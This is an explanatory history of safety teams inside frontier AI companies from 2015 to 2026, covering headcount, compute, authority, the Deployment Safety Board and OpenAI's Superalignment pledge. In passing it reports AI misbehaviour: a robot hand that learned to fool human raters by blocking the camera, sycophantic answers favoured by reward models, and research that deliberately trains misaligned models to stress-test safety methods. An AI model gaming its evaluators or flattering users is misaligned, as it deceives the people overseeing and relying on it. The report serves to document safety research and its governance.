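# Safety teams inside frontier AI companies: their growth, resources, authority and dissolution, 2015 to 2026

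## What a safety team does and how its strength is measured

A safety team is a named group inside an artificial intelligence (AI) company whose main job is to study or limit harm from the company's own systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had several, as have Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. These companies build their products around large models, which are programs that acquire their abilities by training on vast amounts of data rather than by following rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell from a new model's design everything it will be able to do, or how it will behave in situations its developers did not foresee. Safety teams spend much of their time running experiments to find out.

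Outsiders are interested in these groups because the companies have largely governed themselves. In his farewell post of October 2024, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that people inside the companies make many of the decisions about the most advanced AI, rather than having them determined by regulation. So it matters in practice how many of those people work on safety, what equipment they have, and whether anyone must listen to them.

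### Four kinds of work

Alignment research studies how to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. A typical task, listed in Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, is to train a language model to subvert the company's safety techniques and measure how well it succeeds. A technique that still works against a model trained to defeat it deserves more trust than one that researchers have tested only on cooperative models.

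A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause catastrophic harm or seriously help someone cause it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "capability uplift testing" for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the company conducts with government bodies and private firms. Uplift is what a person can achieve with the model beyond what they could achieve without it. The testers define threat models, which are specific ways someone could use a more capable model to cause harm, and check how well the company's defences work against them. Several companies have published safety frameworks, which set consequences for the results of such tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces these frameworks back to September 2023 and finds that they include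 plans to evaluate severe risks and contain them through information security, safeguards and accountability.

Safeguards are measures around a released model that detect or block harmful use. The main task is building classifiers. At Anthropic, these are versions of Claude that each check live conversations for one type of violation. If a classifier flags a user who seems to be writing malware, the system can give the main model extra instructions to steer its answer or, in rare cases, stop the answer. Staff can also warn the user or close the account. According to the recruitment post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, such classifiers run on every conversation with Opus, one of the company's large models. Evaluations often prompt this work. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found in tests that the tool could help people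 send spam, so it built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for abusive accounts.

The fourth kind of work is preparing the company and society for advanced AI. Fortune (2024) described AGI Readiness, the OpenAI team that Brundage led, in roughly those terms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a single system about as capable as a person in all areas. Brundage distinguished OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful systems from the world's readiness to manage them, which includes regulating OpenAI. His teams' work included starting the company's external red-teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave to show developers where it fails.

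These kinds of work do not correspond to separate departments. Anthropic lists safeguards research and pre-release assessments among the topics of its Alignment Science team, although it also has a Safeguards team, and it publishes research on emerging risks through both Alignment Science and a separate Frontier Red Team. A team's name is therefore a poor guide to its members' work, which makes even the simplest measure of strength, the number of people, harder to use.

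### Headcount

Headcount is the number of employees whose main job is safety work, so it depends on which jobs are counted as safety work. For example, Anthropic introduced a Safeguards Research Team of ten named people on its Alignment Science blog. They would work closely with a broader Safeguards organisation responsible for deployment infrastructure, safety mechanisms and user policies. Counting only researchers would give a headcount of ten, but the total would be much larger if it included everyone who keeps harmful use in check, such as policy writers, enforcement staff, data scientists, threat analysts and engineers.

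Other jobs combine safety and product work. Anthropic's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* advertises a job training models to show better moral reasoning, more honesty and good character. That is alignment research by most definitions, but it also produces a chatbot that customers prefer. People who spend a third of their week on safety are similarly hard to count, and an outside analyst usually has to guess the fraction.

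A larger safety team can make up a smaller share of its company. Thirty safety staff are 5 percent of a firm of 600, while sixty are 1.5 percent of a firm of 4,000. Hiring a few hundred salespeople would lower the percentage again even if no safety researchers left. Headcount is a better indicator of how much work a team can do, while share is a better indicator of the company's spending priorities. Neither shows whether the team is large enough, since a firm of 4,000 probably has more models and products to test than a firm of 600.

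Published comparisons have the same problems. Olson's Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), called its figures a “rough estimate”. Mentat’s short summary of the column, *Safety’s rounding error*, objected that nobody had defined what the total measured.

### Compute

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train, test and run models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that cost over $30,000 each, according to *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026). To test whether a safety technique works on a large model, a researcher has to train or run that model, usually many times with small variations. Experiments on smaller models take less compute, but their results may not hold for the large one.

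AI research in general depends on experiments like these. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that 9.6 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of models it released. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, the generation of artificial training data and other research. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the estimates, has also argued that many of the field's notable innovations, such as reasoning models, came from the organisations with the most compute. That argument is about making models more capable. It probably also applies to alignment research on the largest models, but much less to policy work, where extra chips would change little.

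Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, gives the clearest public description of how a laboratory divides its chips, based on conversations with people familiar with one of OpenAI's safety teams. OpenAI budgeted compute for its teams and reassessed the budget every quarter. A researcher with a new project between budget meetings could request "flex" compute, GPU capacity beyond the budget, which senior executives approved or refused. A team's compute over a year therefore depended on both its quarterly allotments and how often executives approved its flex requests.

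Those executives also have to weigh other requests for compute. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI to Spend $100 Billion on Backup Servers for AI Breakthroughs* that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors the company regularly holds up new features or models for lack of compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called the allocation of GPUs "pain and suffering". Even at Nvidia, which designs the chips, the research leader Bryan Catanzaro told Goldman that securing compute for his teams had become one of his main jobs, and that the chief executive sometimes answers that the chips are already sold. Catanzaro's team won more resources for its Nemotron models once colleagues came to see the project as part of Nvidia's future rather than "a science project". A safety team that asks for chips has to win the same kind of argument, often without a product to show.

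Outsiders usually see a safety team's compute as a percentage, and a company could truthfully announce very different percentages for the same spending, depending on the total it uses. If an OpenAI safety team had used $100 million worth of compute in 2024 (an invented figure), that would be 20 percent of the roughly $500 million that Denain and Wu attribute to final training runs, but 2 percent of their estimate of about $5 billion for all research and development compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion that year on inference, the running of finished models for users, and including it would lower the share to about 1.5 percent.

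A safety team's share of compute also shrinks when the company's total grows faster than the team's allocation. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A team that received 20 percent of the 2025 budget and the same sum a year later would have less than 7 percent of the 2026 budget. The same problem affects pledges of a fixed amount of compute, such as OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" for work on controlling superhuman AI.

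Outsiders do not know some companies' total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the capacity a developer uses, which differs from what it owns because some developers rent much of theirs. It estimates that Google DeepMind used between around 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit). The range is wide because Google does not reveal how it splits its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other uses. Even with an exact figure for DeepMind's safety research, its share of the total would be uncertain by a factor of two and a half. Spending is also an imperfect measure. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, because of waiting, debugging and failed jobs, so a dollar spent on experimental compute tends to buy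 fewer calculations.

### Authority

Authority is the formal right to delay, change or stop the training or release of a model. Many safety staff have only the right to advise. In his last post at OpenAI, for example, Brundage advised the executives and the board, but they made the decisions. A team's reporting line, the chain of managers above it, determines who can overrule it. A safety lead who reports to the executive responsible for a launch date is in a weaker position than one who reports to the board, even if their job descriptions are identical.

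OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has the authority to halt a release it finds unsafe. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) asked Kolter whether the panel had ever halted or altered a release. Kolter declined to say, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that the commitments behind the panel could prove important or turn out to be "words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which.

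A veto with no known use is hard to interpret. It may lead developers to fix problems early because they expect the panel to object, or the panel may never object to anything. A delayed launch with a dated, stated reason would be evidence of real authority, and a launch that went ahead over a recorded objection would be evidence against it. Staff also matter, as Calvin noted, because a panel that cannot hire people to check a company's claims has to take them largely on trust.

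### Disbanded, absorbed, renamed or emptied

Safety teams end in several ways, and news reports often don't distinguish between them. In May 2024, OpenAI closed Superalignment, its team for controlling future systems smarter than people. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had “dissolved” the team and would fold it into broader research. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a team can be closed while its members continue the same research elsewhere. The distinctions below separate what happens to the team, its members and their research.

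| Outcome | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbanded | The team no longer exists as a unit. | No manager holds its remit, and no budget line carries its compute. |
| Absorbed | Members continue similar work in other units. | Months later, the same people are publishing or testing on the same subjects, with comparable compute. |
| Renamed | The unit continues under a new name. | Staff lists, tasks and reporting line match before and after the change. |
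| Emptied | The unit survives on paper while its members resign. | Departures pile up, posts stay vacant and projects stop. |

One reorganisation can produce more than one of these results. Brundage explained that AGI Readiness's economic research group would move under OpenAI's new chief economist, the other members would join existing teams, and some projects would pass to a new team called Mission Alignment. The unit ended, but the economic research group stayed together, and the other members' work depended on what their new managers wanted. A new team name also doesn't show that the team itself is new. Brundage had led a team called Policy Research and then one called AGI Readiness, and without the staff lists an outsider cannot tell whether the second was the first renamed.

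Resignations are even less visible, because a company that loses its researchers one at a time has no reorganisation to announce. Fortune (2024) named eight people, including the cofounder John Schulman, who left OpenAI after the two heads of Superalignment resigned. An organisation chart would not show how such losses affect a research programme, particularly when the people who leave designed it.

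Absorption is the hardest outcome to judge from outside. Every member may stay and papers may keep appearing while the group loses its own compute budget and the senior person who argued for it, so headcount would not change. Companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute, so the evidence comes mostly from former and current employees, who have interests of their own. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or company shares they had already earned, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time barred criticism of the company. Public records are less detailed but easier to check. Job advertisements describe a team's tasks, and author lists on papers and blog posts show who is still working on those tasks a year after a reorganisation.

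## The first safety and ethics teams, 2015 to 2023

The first safety teams were small and rarely disclosed their size, and the main public record of them is the author lists on their papers. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, which opened in San Francisco in December 2015, both had groups working on technical safety by 2017. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's safety work from 2016, and Paul Christiano joined him in early 2017. At DeepMind, the cofounder Shane Legg worked on safety with researchers including Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna. The two groups wrote papers together, and some researchers moved between them. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, and Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI in 2021.

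### What the technical teams produced

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out much of the early agenda. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Amodei was still at Google, so the paper is only loosely a product of OpenAI's team. It moved the discussion from speculation about superintelligent machines to accidents that ordinary machine-learning systems could cause. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or disable its own camera so that it sees no mess to clean. The robot might also experiment with a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits from an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. The remaining problem was scalable oversight. An owner cannot check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback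 which objects are rubbish and which, such as a stray phone, belong to someone.

DeepMind's team turned several of these problems into tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which Leike wrote with seven colleagues, described eight small grids that work like simple video games. Every grid gave the learning program a visible reward, and four also had a separate hidden score that measured whether the program behaved as the researchers wanted. In one, the shortest route to the goal involved pushing a box into a corner where it could not be retrieved. Neither of the two standard learning programs the researchers ran handled the grids satisfactorily. This was partly by design, since a program cannot learn to improve a score it doesn't receive, but the grids gave researchers a way to compare proposed solutions.

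The work with the largest consequences was a joint project of the two teams. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Somebody has to write the formula for the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgement:

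1. The program acts in a simulated environment, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts the person's choices. If it scores clip A at *a* and clip B at *b*, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is *e^a / (e^a + e^b)*. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, mean a 73 percent chance that the person picks A.
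3. The first program trains on the reward model's scores, and the person compares new clips as its behaviour changes.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour to make. The researchers spent about two hours writing their own reward formula, and the robot trained on it moved less gracefully. Results on Atari games varied more. OpenAI's announcement also described a failure in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the person judging on screen as if it was grasping it.

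### How a safety method became ChatGPT

OpenAI's safety researchers then applied the method to language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had people compare pieces of text instead of video clips. During one training run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write almost nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished.

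Three years later, the method was ready for customers. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to users' requests and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings, then used its scores to train the language model. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The human-feedback training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

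When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had trained it using the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight changes in how it collected data. The technique, by then known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), soon became standard at other companies.

Supporters of safety teams cite this as their clearest success. A few researchers looked for a way to make a system do what people intend when nobody can write the intention down. They tested a method on toy problems, and within six years it was working in a product with many millions of users. Without this method, the same models would have followed instructions less reliably and probably produced more abusive or dangerous text.

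RLHF made language models much easier to sell, and the success of ChatGPT set off a race among companies to release competing products. Critics therefore argue that the main achievement of OpenAI's safety team was to speed up the development it worried about. Christiano, who had by then left OpenAI, replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that cruder techniques would have made chatbots usable anyway, so the research brought powerful AI forward only a little. He also thought that researchers needed to get the simple method working before they could study harder problems. The first claim is difficult to test because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released a chatbot without RLHF.

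A second doubt is how far RLHF can go, because it teaches a model to produce answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of flattering or wrong answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. The robot hand had the same fault in 2017. OpenAI's alignment researchers wrote in August 2022 that they planned to build on RLHF but did not expect it to be enough for artificial general intelligence.

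RLHF is also an unusual example of safety work because it made the product better, which gave OpenAI commercial reasons to fund it and adopt the results. Its adoption is therefore weak evidence of how a company will respond when a safety team recommends something that would reduce sales or delay a launch.

### OpenAI's safety staff after the departures of 2020 and 2021

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Amodei, by then its vice president of research, was leaving. His sister Daniela Amodei, the vice president of safety and policy, left around the same time, as did Chris Olah, who led interpretability research (working out what happens inside a model), and Jack Clark, the policy director. All four co-founded Anthropic. Christiano left in January 2021 to start a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

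In *Common Misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, disputed the common view that the split took most of OpenAI's safety staff. Apart from interpretability, he wrote, the main alignment group at the time was the seven-person Reflection team. In August 2022, four of the seven still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. Hilton cautioned that this fact alone did not give the full picture, and he was writing as an employee, but a 2020 paper lists the team's members, so his claim is easy to check.

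OpenAI's larger loss was probably the two vice presidents who could argue for safety work among the executives who set budgets and launch dates. The company gave Mira Murati responsibility for research, product and partnerships, so one executive now oversaw both the researchers who might find a problem and the staff who wanted to release products.

Leike arrived from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead the alignment work, and the Reflection team became the Alignment team. It produced InstructGPT and then started on problems that RLHF could not solve. In a 2022 project, it trained models to critique summaries, which helped people find errors they would otherwise have missed. The project tried to address the oversight problem from 2016, in which the supervisor cannot check everything unaided.

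The rebuilding went quickly. Hilton estimated that in August 2022 OpenAI had about 30 people working on alignment research, about 100 on making models more capable, and 15 on policy research. Alignment researchers were therefore about a fifth of all researchers and, since researchers made up around half of the staff, about a tenth of the company.

### Ethics teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta

The technical teams worked largely on problems they expected in future systems. Larger technology companies also set up ethics teams, which dealt mostly with harms from products already in use, such as software that works worse for some ethnic groups or discriminates between them. The ethics teams were safety teams too, and they came into conflict with management sooner than the technical teams did.

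Google's Ethical AI group, led by Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, had introduced model cards, short documents that report how well a model performs for different groups of people. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she had written with colleagues inside and outside the company, or remove the Google employees' names from it. The paper criticised large language models for their energy use, biased training data and tendency to produce fluent text without understanding. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment in December. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant research and that the company had accepted her resignation. Gebru said that Google had fired her.

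In February 2021, Google also fired Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files outside the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. Critics inside and outside Google saw the two firings as punishment for research that was bad for business, and thousands of employees and academics signed a letter supporting Gebru. Several other leaders left afterward. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023), their departures damaged Google's credibility on responsible AI.

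Google kept the Ethical AI group and put the engineer Marian Croak in charge of a wider responsible AI organisation. In May 2021 she said she would double the organisation to 200 researchers. Measured by headcount, Google's ethics work would have grown during the period when the Ethical AI group lost both of its leaders.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, and then shrank in two steps. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles, and Ethics and Society helped product designers apply them. One former employee told Platformer that designers would read the principles and not know how they applied to their work. The team had made a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might hurt people and discussed it during development.

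In October 2022, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. In a meeting, a recording of which Platformer obtained, corporate vice president John Montgomery attributed the change to strong pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. He said the team was "evolving" rather than disappearing, because its work would move into the product teams. The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of layoffs of 10,000 employees.

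Microsoft's public explanation differed from the one in the recording. The company said that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for applying its principles. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, asked sarcastically whether there could be too much focus on AI ethics. The public explanation and the recorded one could both be true, since Microsoft may have employed more people with some responsibility for ethics while losing the only group that worked on it full time alongside designers. By Platformer's count, the company still had three groups working on AI risks.

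The team could only recommend changes to products, as one of its last projects shows. In 2022, it tested Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions, and found that a prompt naming an artist and a medium produced images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. In a memo, the team recommended blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where artists could sell their work, but a product group decided what to do. Employees say that Microsoft adopted neither measure before launching the tool in several countries that October. Microsoft says that it modified the tool before launch in response to the memo.

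Meta closed two such teams within about 14 months. The first, Responsible Innovation, had around two dozen engineers and ethics specialists to help product teams notice possible harms early. Meta ended it in September 2022 but said it remained committed to the team's aims. The company planned to reassign most members, but Fortune (2022) reported that it did not guarantee all of them new jobs.

The second was Responsible AI, which Meta set up in 2019 and broke up in November 2023. Maginative's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team* describes the team's work on bias in algorithms, a problem that had already led to a settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice over discriminatory housing advertisements. Verdict reported that most members moved to the generative AI group, which Meta had created that February to build products, and the rest went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted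 to bring the staff closer to "core product development", according to Computing. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said that the company would keep investing in safe AI and that the former members would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta.

Meta's responsible AI team had already shrunk by the time the company disbanded it. Some members had lost their jobs earlier in 2023, as TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* noted, and former leaders who had argued for AI ethics inside the company had also left. Business Insider had reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before carrying out its proposals. If so, the members who moved into product groups may have lost less authority than the headlines suggested, because they had little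 to start with. The critics' larger worry was that people who report to a product manager have less reason to object to the product.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building OpenAI's technology into products such as the Bing search engine. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. Unlike the ethics teams, the board was supposed to give or withhold approval. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023, was an early test of whether that approval mattered.

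In a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted in June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo alleged that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, the year he joined OpenAI as a governance researcher. He said that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that others had told him Microsoft did not get the board's approval before the test. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

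When the article first appeared, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved it.

There is good evidence that Microsoft tested a chatbot in India, but less evidence about which model it used. In February 2023, after users had complained about Bing's hostile and erratic replies, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". GPT-4 did not exist then. The testing continued, and Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* described a public test in November 2022 of a chatbot codenamed Sidney. Users were already complaining that it became erratic in long conversations. GPT-4 had been finished for about three months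 by that date, so Microsoft could have started with an older model and switched to GPT-4.

Kokotajlo's account was partly second-hand, but Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, also drew on insiders for a book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, states that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell his board of directors. The two accounts make the unapproved test likely, though they may rely on some of the same people. "Release" is a slightly strong word for a limited test, but the test involved members of the public, and the committee was meant to review models before they reached the public.

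The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about putting an early version of the model into Bing because its answers could be inaccurate or bizarre. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, Microsoft went ahead anyway. OpenAI had to persuade executives at another company, who were then under the pressure that Montgomery described to his ethics team.

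OpenAI's directors had trouble learning what the joint board had decided. Hagey reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told them the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This is the best sign that the joint board did not approve everything submitted to it, although it isn't clear whether it had rejected the other two or had not yet considered them.

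More evidence came out in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk was an early funder of OpenAI and now runs a rival company. The court heard a recorded deposition from Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Murati testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. The lawyers had not cleared it, and Murati testified that she did not believe Altman was telling the truth.

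Murati's testimony probably concerns the release of a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, rather than the test in India. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Murati testified under oath about a conversation she took part in, which makes her a stronger witness than Kokotajlo was on the Indian test.

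Molo put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer replied that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, the Piedmont Exedra reported. Molo had asked him to assume the facts, so his answer is not evidence that they are true. Natasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. They could have checked Altman's account of the three enhancements by asking the Deployment Safety Board for its decisions in writing.

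## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the promise of 20 percent of compute, 2023

On 5 July 2023, about seven months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI announced a safety team called Superalignment. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already ran the alignment work. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". Superintelligence meant AI systems much smarter than people. The company wrote that such systems could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and that nobody at OpenAI knew how to control them.

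RLHF depends on human raters, and no rater can tell whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run. OpenAI wanted the new team to find methods that would work on output this complex before anyone needed them.

Leike told Daniel Filan, in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. It was smaller than the group of about 30 alignment researchers Hilton had counted at OpenAI a year earlier because the company had split up the work. Half of the old alignment team had worked on current models, mainly GPT-4. After ChatGPT's success, that work spread to other teams and involved more than a hundred people, by Leike's estimate. The half that studied future systems became Superalignment. OpenAI also set up a separate Preparedness team that autumn to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

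### The plan for an automated researcher

Leike doubted that Superalignment would ever exceed a hundred people, because he wanted AI to do most of the work. The team would build what OpenAI called a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run many copies of it. The copies would work out how to align a somewhat more capable system, which would do the same for its own successor, and so on up to superintelligence. Leike hoped to automate 99 or even 99.9 percent of the tasks in alignment research. If people had to do only 1 percent of the work, the same staff could complete about a hundred times as much.

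Leike expected the AI industry to automate ordinary engineering, such as running experiments, without his team's help. Superalignment would focus on judgements specific to its field, such as which experiment to run next when experts disagree about the most promising approach.

The automated researcher would also have to be trustworthy, and OpenAI described three stages of work on that:

1. **Training.** AI systems would help people evaluate work that is too difficult to judge unaided. The team would also study how a model applies what it learned on tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't.
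2. **Validation.** Automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. **Stress testing.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods caught them.

Leike gave Filan a rough timetable. By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques it would use, and by mid-2026 it should have mostly finished the automated researcher, leaving a year to apply it to superintelligence. He had already tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it wasn't smart enough to be useful. If models improved more slowly than he expected, the project would take longer, but the danger would also be further away. If the models improved on schedule but the safety methods did not, he said, OpenAI would have to tell the public it had missed its goal.

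The plan also explains why the team wanted so much compute. An automated research group can grow by buying more chips instead of hiring more people, a strategy Leike described as turning compute into alignment.

### What the 20 percent could mean

OpenAI worded the compute pledge in two ways on the same page. In the introduction, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on the same problem. Leike said in interviews that "secured" meant all the compute OpenAI then had or had ordered. He told Filan that the company had wanted a share large enough to show it was serious, but small enough that it could still train leading models.

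His definition specifies which chips count, but not how much time on them the researchers would get each year. According to Kahn, OpenAI never told the team how much to expect. One of Kahn's sources said that the promise could have meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent for the first three years, with most of the compute coming in the fourth.

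An illustrative calculation shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI's July 2023 fleet supplies 100 units of compute a year and the company's total supply triples annually, which is roughly the growth Epoch AI reported for OpenAI's compute budget between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI would then have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in successive years, or 4,000 in total.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in years 1 to 4 | Total units | Share of all compute over four years | Share in year 4 |
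|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 2% | 0.7% |
| A fifth of one year's supply, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 20 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of all compute as it grows | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 800 | 20% | 20% |

Under the most generous reading, the team would get 40 times as much compute as under the least generous. That reading is also the hardest to reconcile with the words "secured to date", although some readers understood the pledge that way. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which changes a promise about existing chips into one about future purchases. The Decoder's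 *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* was closer to the original wording, describing the pledge as a fifth of "today's secured computing power".

Chips on order raise the base for the calculation. If OpenAI's contracts in July 2023 already covered the whole of the second year's 300 units, a fifth would be 20 units in the first year and 60 in each of the other three, which adds up to 200 units, or 5 percent of the four-year total. OpenAI did not publish the size of its orders, so outsiders could not work out the real figure.

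The back-loaded reading is the least useful to a research team, which would wait three years for most of its compute, but it is the easiest for a company to defend. OpenAI could have given the researchers 2 percent in the first year, and nobody could have shown until 2027 that it had broken its promise. When OpenAI closed the team after less than a year, Kahn's sources said the team had never received anything close to 20 percent, but they could not point to a published schedule that the company had broken.

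OpenAI also left open who would use the compute. Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it was for solving the alignment problem and not necessarily for his team. For example, Superalignment might develop a method on small models, and a group better at large-scale training might then use most of the compute. This is a sensible way to organise research, but it makes the pledge harder to check. If a product team trained a commercial model with one of Superalignment's methods, OpenAI could in principle count some of that training towards the 20 percent. The company published no rule for what counted and did not promise to report how much compute it used.

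One of Wiblin's listeners pointed out in 2023 that the pledged amount might become relatively small as OpenAI bought more chips, and asked whether the company was increasing its investment in more capable models much faster than in alignment. Leike answered that the better comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, and that the new commitment was much more than three times as large. He was also confident that he could get more compute if he had a good plan for it. That would have required executives to approve future requests, which the pledge did not oblige them to do.

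### Supporters and sceptics

Many people who worried about AI welcomed the announcement. Scott Alexander, in a passage from his newsletter Astral Codex Ten quoted in Scene Wiki's *Jan Leike*, wrote that it was strong evidence that OpenAI cared about alignment. He thought the company was committing more resources "than would be worth spending on a posture". Leike called the commitment the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than everyone had spent on the problem until then. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), praised "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower". He noted that a fifth of existing compute was less than a fifth of future compute, but still considered the commitment far more than anyone had expected.

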